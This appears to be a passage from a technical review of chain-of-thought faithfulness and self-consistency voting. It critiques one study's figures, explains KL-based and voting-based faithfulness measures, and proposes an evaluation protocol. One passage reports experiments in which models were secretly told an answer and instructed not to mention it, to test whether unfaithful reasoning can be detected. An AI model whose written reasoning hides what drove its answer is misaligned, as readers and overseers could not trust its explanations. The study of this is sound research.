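Claude's reported accuracy of 74.3 percent suggests missing data, because accuracy on 100 problems must be a whole percentage. With 100 problems or fewer, only totals of 35, 70 and 74 can give a score that rounds to 74.3 percent. Results for at least 26 problems may therefore be missing, unless the figure is an average over repeated runs that the paper doesn't describe. But the paper's breakdown by difficulty covers all 100 problems. In that breakdown, Claude with 20 paths failed 18 of the 78 problems it had solved with one path and solved 14 of the other 22, which makes 74 correct. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy or how the program handled failed requests.

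Failed requests could also explain the jump in faithfulness. If a direct answer is missing or unreadable, it differs from every path's answer, and a simple comparison would count all those paths as faithful. Mehta sent 100 requests at a time and had the program slow down when the service refused them, so some requests probably failed. His total of 26 calls per problem equals the number of paths (1 + 5 + 20), which leaves none for the direct answers. Only the released data could show what happened.

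A score of 0.891 is barely possible given Claude's other results. Of its 78 correct single paths, at most 27 differed from the direct answer, so the direct answer was right on at least 51 problems. If the direct answers stayed the same and the five-path vote was right on 74 problems, both were right on at least 25. A winning answer normally has at least two of the five votes, so at least 50 of the 500 paths should agree with the direct answer. The reported score implies that about 55 did. To get that score, the vote would have to fail on about half of the problems that Claude could solve without reasoning, and win by the narrowest margin on the rest.

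Mehta also understates the uncertainty. For 100 yes-or-no scores with an average of 0.270, the 95 percent confidence interval should run from about 0.18 to 0.36, but Mehta gives 0.23 to 0.31. A single-path accuracy of 78 percent is strangely low for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on grade-school problems. GPT-3.5-turbo did better on the same dataset in 2023, with few-shot prompts and self-verification. When Mehta's program finds no recognisable answer phrase, it takes the last number in the response, so it may have misread some correct solutions.

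Even with perfect data, the score would be hard to interpret, because it penalises a model for being able to answer directly. If a model can give 39 for the Leah problem without reasoning, the sound path counts as unfaithful. The slip path, which ends in 49, counts as faithful because of its mistake. For a model whose paths are always right, the score is the share of problems it gets wrong without reasoning. DeepSeek comes close to this case. Its paths were 98 percent accurate and 44 percent of them differed from the direct answer, so its direct answers must have been right on 54 to 58 percent of the problems. This score doesn't show whether the written steps describe what the model did. The title of *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) expresses a similar worry.

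Mehta also misreports one earlier result. He writes that Lanham and colleagues found that larger models were generally more faithful, but they reported less faithful reasoning from larger models on most tasks.

The scores would depend on the vote if they were averaged over only the paths with the winning answer. Suppose the direct answer is 39 and seven of ten paths also reach 39. The average is 0.3 over all ten paths but 0 over the winning ones. If the direct answer is instead 49 and loses the vote with three of ten paths agreeing, the score rises from 0.7 to 1. A capable model's direct answer will more often match the winner, so scoring only the winning paths would tend to lower the result. This method couldn't produce Claude's 0.891, because the direct answer and the vote agree on at least 25 of the 100 problems, which caps the score at 0.75.

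Mehta's study therefore gives no good evidence that voting changes causal faithfulness in any model. GPT-5.2's accuracy gain from one path to five is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but the gain with 20 paths is not.

### Supported and unsupported dependence

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, look inside a single path. They ask whether the model, when it writes a step, relies on the earlier steps that logically support it or on other parts of the text. Another language model first reads the rationale and lists, for each step and for the answer, the smallest set of earlier steps from which it follows, given the problem. The researchers then compare the model's next-token probabilities in three conditions:

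- P_all, with the problem and all earlier steps
- P_sup, with the problem and only the supporting steps
- P_none, with the problem and no earlier steps

In every condition, the model also sees the part of the current step it has already written. The difference between two sets of probabilities is their KL divergence, which is 0 if they are identical and grows as they move apart. Added up over the tokens of a step, this gives

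D₁ = KL(P_all ‖ P_sup), D₂ = KL(P_sup ‖ P_none), unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂).

D₂ measures how much the answer depends on the supporting steps, and D₁ measures how much the rest of the text adds to that dependence. For the answer line of the sound path, the supporting step is "That leaves 74 − 35 = 39". Suppose the model gives the token 39 a probability of 0.95 with all steps, 0.90 with only the supporting step and 0.50 with none. If all other tokens count as one alternative, D₁ is 0.017 and D₂ is 0.368, so the unfaithfulness is about 4 percent. If the probability with only the supporting step were 0.60, the unfaithfulness would be about 94 percent, because most of the increase in the model's confidence would come from text that doesn't logically support the answer.

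The measure responds to hidden influences, though often weakly. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving models secret information. In one condition, they gave the model its own earlier answer, said that an expert considered it correct and told the model not to mention this. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, unfaithfulness at the answer rose from 3.14 to 5.01 percent on MATH, from 2.93 to 6.21 percent on Omni-MATH-2 (harder competition problems) and from 5.45 to 7.73 percent on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require linking several facts. In another, they secretly supplied an outline of the solution. Unfaithfulness over the whole response then rose clearly on 2WikiMultiHopQA (from 25.97 to 32.84 percent) but by only 0.82 points on Omni-MATH-2, which could be noise.

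Unfaithfulness at the answer correlated with uncertainty about the answer's wording, with rank correlations from 0.33 to 0.80 across the models and datasets. Unfaithfulness over the whole response had no clear link with that uncertainty.

Unfaithfulness was weakly related to correctness, and the direction differed between datasets. Liu and colleagues paired wrong answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B with right ones. The share of pairs in which the wrong answer had higher unfaithfulness, minus the share in which it had lower, was −0.12 on both mathematical datasets and 0.25 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. This suggests that choosing paths for their right answers would have no consistent effect on this kind of faithfulness. However, these comparisons were across problems, and they didn't test voting or compare several paths for the same problem.

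The list of supporting steps depends on the model that extracts it, but three extractors produced largely the same lists for the same responses from one model on MATH, with an average overlap (F1) between 0.92 and 0.95. A more important limit is that the measure covers only dependence on earlier steps. If a model is already sure of 39 from the problem alone, all three probabilities are close to 1, D₁ and D₂ are both close to 0, and the ratio divides one tiny number by another. The early-answering test would classify such a path as unfaithful, while this measure has almost no dependence to assess.

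### The missing vote

Even if a path passes all these tests and its text accurately shows how the model reached that path's answer, the text is an incomplete account of a voted answer because it doesn't mention the other paths. If seven of ten paths for the Leah problem end in 39 and three in 49, removing the printed path still leaves 39 ahead by six votes to three. By the logic of the early-answering test, the printed rationale wasn't necessary for the calibrated answer.

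In a close vote, one path can decide the outcome. In an example from Mehta's appendix, the question is how much a babysitter earns for 50 minutes at 12 dollars an hour. Five paths give 10, 12, 12, 12 and 10, so the vote returns 12, but the correct answer is 10. Removing any one of the three paths for 12 would tie the vote, and Mehta's rule for ties would then return the first answer, 10. A reader who sees only one of the paths for 12 can't tell that two of the five disagreed or that removing one path would have changed the answer.

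A faithful account of a voted answer would have to contain at least

- the number of paths and the votes for each answer, including any paths whose answers the program couldn't read
- the rule that turned the votes into an answer, including the rule for ties
- the way the program chose the printed path from those that agreed.

For the Leah problem, the notice could read: "Ten attempts gave 39 seven times and 49 three times. The system returned the most frequent answer and picked the reasoning below at random from the seven attempts that gave 39." The program that counts the votes can produce this notice from its own records, so nobody has to probe the model to check it. The notice doesn't explain why seven attempts reached 39 or show that their reasoning is sound.

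After self-verification, the account would need the candidates' scores and the checks behind them, such as the backward solutions for X.

Readers might take seven votes out of ten as a 70 percent chance of being right, which could be badly wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowered accuracy on most of the hard science problems it tested with small models, and that the share of agreeing paths did not show which problems would benefit from a vote. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that models are wrong less often when they reason, but that their remaining errors tend to fall on the same wrong answer, so agreement among reasoning paths is weaker evidence than it would be if the errors were scattered. The account should include the vote count because it determined the answer, but a system should check the count against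 actual accuracy before presenting it as confidence.

A model could also summarise all ten paths for the reader, including those that lost the vote. The summary would be written after the vote and could misreport the paths, just as a rationale can misreport a calculation, but readers could check it against the paths if the system kept them.

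## Can selection improve both the answer and the rationale?

A system can try to improve the rationale it shows without affecting accuracy. It first picks the answer by vote, then shows the highest-scoring rationale among the reasoning paths that reached that answer. Whether this gives the reader a better rationale depends on how well the score measures quality.

### Choosing a rationale after the vote

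The table shows five invented paths for the Leah problem. Four of them reach 39, so the majority answer is 39 whichever of the four the system displays. The last column gives a reader's rating of each path's text from 1 to 5.

| Invented path | Answer | Faithfulness | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound path | 39 | 0.85 | 5 |
| Subtracts first: 42 − 35 = 7, then 7 + 32 = 39 | 39 | 0.83 | 5 |
| Lucky path, with 32 + 42 = 64 | 39 | 0.84 | 2 |
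| Repeats the problem, then states 39 | 39 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Slip path | 49 | 0.85 | 3 |

Picking at random among the four winning paths gives an average faithfulness of 0.87 and an average rating of 3.25. Picking the path with the highest faithfulness raises faithfulness to 0.96 but lowers the rating to 1, because the path that matches the problem best is the one that copies it. If the system first discards paths without a correct calculation, it shows the sound path, which has a rating of 5 and a faithfulness of 0.85, slightly below the random average.

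Copying is an extreme case, but choosing by any noisy score inflates that score. Suppose the scores of four agreeing rationales are independent and normally distributed, with the same mean and a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so selecting it raises the displayed score by about 2.1 points. If only a quarter of the variance reflects real quality and the rest is noise, quality rises by a quarter as much, or about 0.5 points. With ten agreeing rationales, the score rises by 3.1 points and quality by 0.8, so the overstatement grows with the number of rationales.

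The selected rationales therefore need to be evaluated with a different measure from the one used to select them. Informativeness would be a poor choice for evaluating rationales selected for faithfulness, since both scores use the same embedding model and may share its errors. Golovneva and colleagues' human ratings for GSM8K suggest selecting by step consistency and not by perplexity, but those ratings mostly compared rationales for different problems.

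### Step checks that influence the answer

Other methods let the quality of the reasoning affect the answer too. In *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024), a model checks each step of its own reasoning paths for relevance to the problem, correct arithmetic and contradictions with earlier steps. For the arithmetic check, the model extracts the equations and a program calculates them. The method uses the perplexity of each step as a fourth signal, assuming that more predictable steps are better.

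The arithmetic check should catch the false equations in the lucky path and the slip path, which the text scores largely miss. For each check, the method takes the geometric mean over the steps, so one bad step lowers the result sharply. Step scores of 0.1, 1 and 1 give 0.46, while their ordinary average is 0.70. The path's total is a weighted average of the four signals in which perplexity counts twice.

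The researchers sampled 40 paths per question from Falcon-40B-Instruct, an open model from 2023, and returned the answer of a single path. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of three ways of choosing that path.

| Dataset | Random path | Lowest perplexity | All checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 29.2 | 40.5 | 45.9 |
| SVAMP | 38.8 | 53.5 | 56.4 |
| CSQA | 47.9 | 48.8 | 56.8 |
| StrategyQA | 56.0 | 60.9 | 57.2 |

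Perplexity was the most useful single signal on GSM8K, where it reached 41.5 percent accuracy in a separate test, while none of the other three exceeded 36 percent. The test compared paths that answered the same question and measured whether the answer was right, so this result does not necessarily conflict with the human ratings of text quality, in which more predictable GSM8K rationales tended to be worse.

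Weighting votes by the checks also beat plain voting on the same paths in 78 of 81 comparisons. The effect on the rationales is unknown because nobody compared the selected ones with the others. Eight annotators assessed the checks, and their judgements correlated only weakly with the relevance and consistency scores.

### Reasoning-aware self-consistency

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Aware Self-Consistency*, evaluated both the accuracy of the answers and the text of the rationales. A small statistical model, trained to predict whether the answer is right, scores each new reasoning path between 0 and 1. Its inputs include the path's length, the number of steps, the words it shares with the question, and whether its answer has occurred before. Sampling stops once five paths have scored at least 0.5. The method then takes a vote among those five, weighted by score, and returns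 the highest-scoring path that has the winning answer.

The method was about as accurate as plain voting over 40 paths but needed far fewer paths. On mathematical problems, GPT-4 reached 87.5 percent with both methods, but this one used an average of 4.6 paths instead of 40. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 69.4 percent with 6.6 paths, compared with 69.1 percent for plain voting. Accuracy fell in some cases, such as from 47.3 to 45.3 percent for the smaller model Vicuna-13B on symbolic tasks.

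Ten annotators with technical degrees rated rationales for 200 questions. The selected rationales averaged 4.7 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for a random path with the correct answer. Since every baseline path already had the correct answer, the gain can't come from replacing wrong answers. The annotators were also independent of the selection score, which avoids the inflation described above.

The researchers took the 200 questions from the data they had used to train the scoring model, so the results may overstate how well it performs. Their description of the rating procedure doesn't mention hiding the method from the annotators, and they give no uncertainty interval for the difference. The annotators judged overall quality and coherence, although the researchers call the rating a measure of faithfulness.

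Among the scoring model's inputs, whether an answer had occurred before correlated with correctness at 0.40, while no feature of the reasoning text had a correlation stronger than 0.09 in either direction. If the trained model weights its inputs accordingly, the first path to reach the answer 39 gets a lower score than an identical path that arrives later, because no earlier path has the same answer. Word overlap with the question correlated slightly negatively with correctness (−0.04). Selecting by this score could therefore reduce the similarity to the problem that faithfulness and informativeness measure, even while people prefer the text.

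### Confident paths and good reasoning

Many systems use the model's confidence to choose an output. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, tested whether this also selects good reasoning. They took 16 paths per question from nine open-weight models on six benchmarks and measured each path's confidence as the average probability of its least likely tokens. GPT-4o-mini then scored the reasoning for faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality, and the researchers converted the scores to a 0–100 scale.

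| Model | Judged quality, most confident half | Judged quality, most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 85.7 | 88.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 72.2 | 79.9 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 81.5 | 69.7 |

Stricter selection improved the reasoning of the two DeepSeek models but made Phi-4-Reasoning's much worse. The decline would not have been visible from accuracy alone, since Phi-4-Reasoning gave the right answer 79.3 percent of the time in its most confident tenth, compared with 77.1 percent for the larger DeepSeek model. Pathak and colleagues found that Phi-4-Reasoning's confident paths often surrounded a correct answer with degenerate text.

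In a blind check with ten human annotators and 500 labelled samples, the judge came within one point of the human score (out of 5) in 78 percent of cases, with a rank correlation of 0.73. This agreement is good enough to compare large groups, but the judge also saw the correct answer, which may have influenced its ratings of the text. The researchers also ranked the paths of all questions together, so the most confident tenth contains a different mix of questions from the most confident half. The results show that selecting paths by confidence can favour poor reasoning, but they don't measure what happens when a system chooses among ten paths for one question.

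### Weighted votes in 2026

Confidence weighting did poorly on accuracy in the broadest recent test. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* compared seven weighting methods with plain voting across eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than plain voting after correction for multiple tests. Five had a p-value below 0.05 before correction, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. With eight paths per question, weighted and plain voting gave the same answer in 98.5 percent of cases. Where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3 percent of the time.

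Whether higher confidence predicts a right answer can also depend on whether the model's reasoning mode is on. The same study trained a combination of six signals to predict correctness. For Qwen3-8B without reasoning, the log-probability of the answer had a weight of +0.129, so higher confidence pointed towards a right answer. With reasoning on, the weight was −0.176. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the weight was negative in both modes. A system that displays the path with the most confident answer could favour better paths in one mode and worse ones in the other. The study tested only weighting, so it doesn't rule out gains from filtering paths or from choosing a rationale after the vote.

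All these signals come from paths the model has already written. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* instead truncates a path, has the model complete it again, and checks whether the answer recurs. When the path is cut after three quarters of its tokens, a recurring answer gets a weight of 1. If the two answers differ, each gets a smaller weight, 1/8 in the most selective version.

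A short calculation shows why this can succeed where plain voting fails. Suppose a question has only two possible answers, the right one appears in a share π of the paths, and right and wrong answers recur with probabilities r_C and r_W. Pairs with two different answers add the same weight to both sides, so only matching pairs decide the outcome. With enough paths, the right answer wins if

π r_C > (1 − π) r_W, or π > r_W / (r_C + r_W).

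On FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of hard science questions, GPT-OSS-120B repeated right answers in 66.0 percent of cases and wrong ones in 22.3 percent. At these rates, the right answer needs about 25 percent of the paths to be selected, instead of half. Nemotron2-9B's rates were 45.0 and 37.5 percent, so the right answer still needs about 45 percent of the paths. These rates are averages over questions, and right answers recur less often on harder questions, so the advantage there is probably smaller.

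The paper tested five reasoning models on four benchmarks. Across the 20 combinations, the method needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than plain voting to come within 1 percent of the accuracy gain that plain voting can achieve over a single path. It gave little or no benefit where a single path was already nearly as accurate as the vote.

These results cover accuracy and compute, not the quality of the rationales. Recurrence may be a weak guide to that quality, because a reasoning path that contains its answer by the three-quarter mark will probably end with the same answer even if its explanation is poor.

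### When the vote is wrong

Choosing a better rationale for the winning answer doesn't help when that answer is wrong, and it might make the answer more convincing. The winning answer is often wrong on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* tested two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting over 64 reasoning paths gave lower expected accuracy than using a single path on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7 percent for Llama-3-8B.

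Average accuracy nevertheless rose, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent. Two invented questions show how both can be true. On the first, 30 percent of the paths are right and 50 percent share one wrong answer, so a large vote is almost always wrong and expected accuracy falls from 30 percent to about 0. On the second, 40 percent are right and the rest split evenly among three wrong answers, so a large vote is almost always right and expected accuracy rises from 40 percent to about 100. The average across the two questions rises from 35 to 50 percent. In the study, a few large gains likewise outweighed many smaller losses.

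Both models had little skill on this benchmark, where guessing gets 25 percent of questions right, and neither was a reasoning model. In the comparison of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, fewer than half the samples were right on 36.9 percent of questions without reasoning and on 13.6 percent with it. Reasoning therefore leaves fewer questions that voting can get wrong, although the remaining wrong answers agree with each other more often.

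*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) separates rescues, where another method's answer corrects a wrong majority vote, from regressions, where it replaces a correct vote with a wrong answer. With R rescues and D regressions in N cases, accuracy changes by (R − D)/N, so methods with the same gain can introduce very different numbers of new errors.

One experiment tested three open reasoning models on 150 competition-mathematics questions. It started with an answer chosen by a vote over 16 reasoning paths, which eight further attempts could override if enough of them agreed on another answer. When the attempts were programs that the model wrote and a computer ran, requiring at least five to agree corrected 2.81 wrong answers per 100 cases and changed 0.67 correct answers to wrong ones. Requiring at least six corrected 2.59 per 100 and made no correct answers wrong.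 When the same model made the eight attempts by ordinary reasoning instead, they rarely overrode the vote.

Help from a more accurate model produced more rescues, up to 9.04 per 100 cases. But when the weakest of the three models supplied the vote, the combination was less accurate than a vote over the helper's eight responses alone. The other combinations had no clear advantage over the better model alone.

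Overrides also affect which rationale a system can show. When the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 paths in only 43 percent of cases (95 percent interval 32 to 56). In the other cases, choosing a different path cannot correct the answer or the rationale. If a program supplies the right answer in those cases, no sampled path explains it, so the system has to show the program or generate an explanation afterward.

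### A protocol for measuring both effects

A sound experiment should apply every method to the same stored pool of paths for each question. If each method had its own samples, the effect of selection would be mixed with that of sampling. The average score of all paths in the pool can also serve as the baseline, because it equals the expected score of a path picked at random. This baseline avoids the doubt about where Deng and colleagues' uncalibrated path came from.

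Each method needs a stated rule for the displayed path, including what happens in a tie. The researchers can then report three averages, which separate the effect of the vote from that of the choice after it. For the five Leah paths they are:

| Displayed path | Average faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Random path from the pool | 0.866 |
| Random path with the winning answer | 0.870 |
| Winning path with the highest faithfulness | 0.960 |

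The vote adds 0.004, and the choice among the winning paths adds 0.090. The same three averages are also needed for the human ratings, because in this case they would show that the 0.090 gain comes from copying.

The comparison should be paired within each question, as *When Self-Consistency Backfires* shows. It measured the margin between the probabilities of the chosen option and the next-best one. Across all questions, this margin was very large (above 10 on a natural-log scale) for 82.0 percent of correct samples and 76.2 percent of incorrect ones. Within the same question, the difference between correct and incorrect samples was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −5.0 to 2.2. The margin helped to tell easy questions from hard ones but gave no detectable help in choosing between two answers to the same question, which is what a selection method has to do.

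Reports should also break down results by what changed, because questions with an unchanged path dilute the average. They should separate questions where the text changed but the answer didn't from rescues, where a wrong answer became right, and regressions, where a right answer became wrong. Otherwise, a reader can't tell better explanations of the same answer from explanations of different answers.

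Many signals partly measure length, so it needs its own control. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, counts of words such as "maybe" and "wait" seemed to predict Qwen3-8B's errors on mathematics problems well, with an AUROC of 0.807 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The AUROC fell to 0.474 after the analysis controlled for output length. A simple safeguard is to include rules that always show the shortest or the longest winning path as baselines. If the paths chosen by either rule are rated as highly as those chosen by an elaborate score, the score adds nothing useful.

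Uncertainty intervals should come from resampling whole questions, as Ma and Zhang do, because paths for the same question share its difficulty. Treating ten paths as ten independent observations would make the intervals too narrow. The analysis also has to correct for multiple comparisons.

Finally, people should rate the rationales without knowing which method chose them. Annotators could see two rationales with the same answer to the same question, in random order, so that a correct answer doesn't raise a poor rationale's rating. If the difference between the two ratings has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, 200 questions give a 95 percent confidence interval of about ±0.17 points, narrow enough to confirm a gain as large as the 0.7 points Wan and colleagues reported. An interval of ±0.05 points would take about 2,200 questions.
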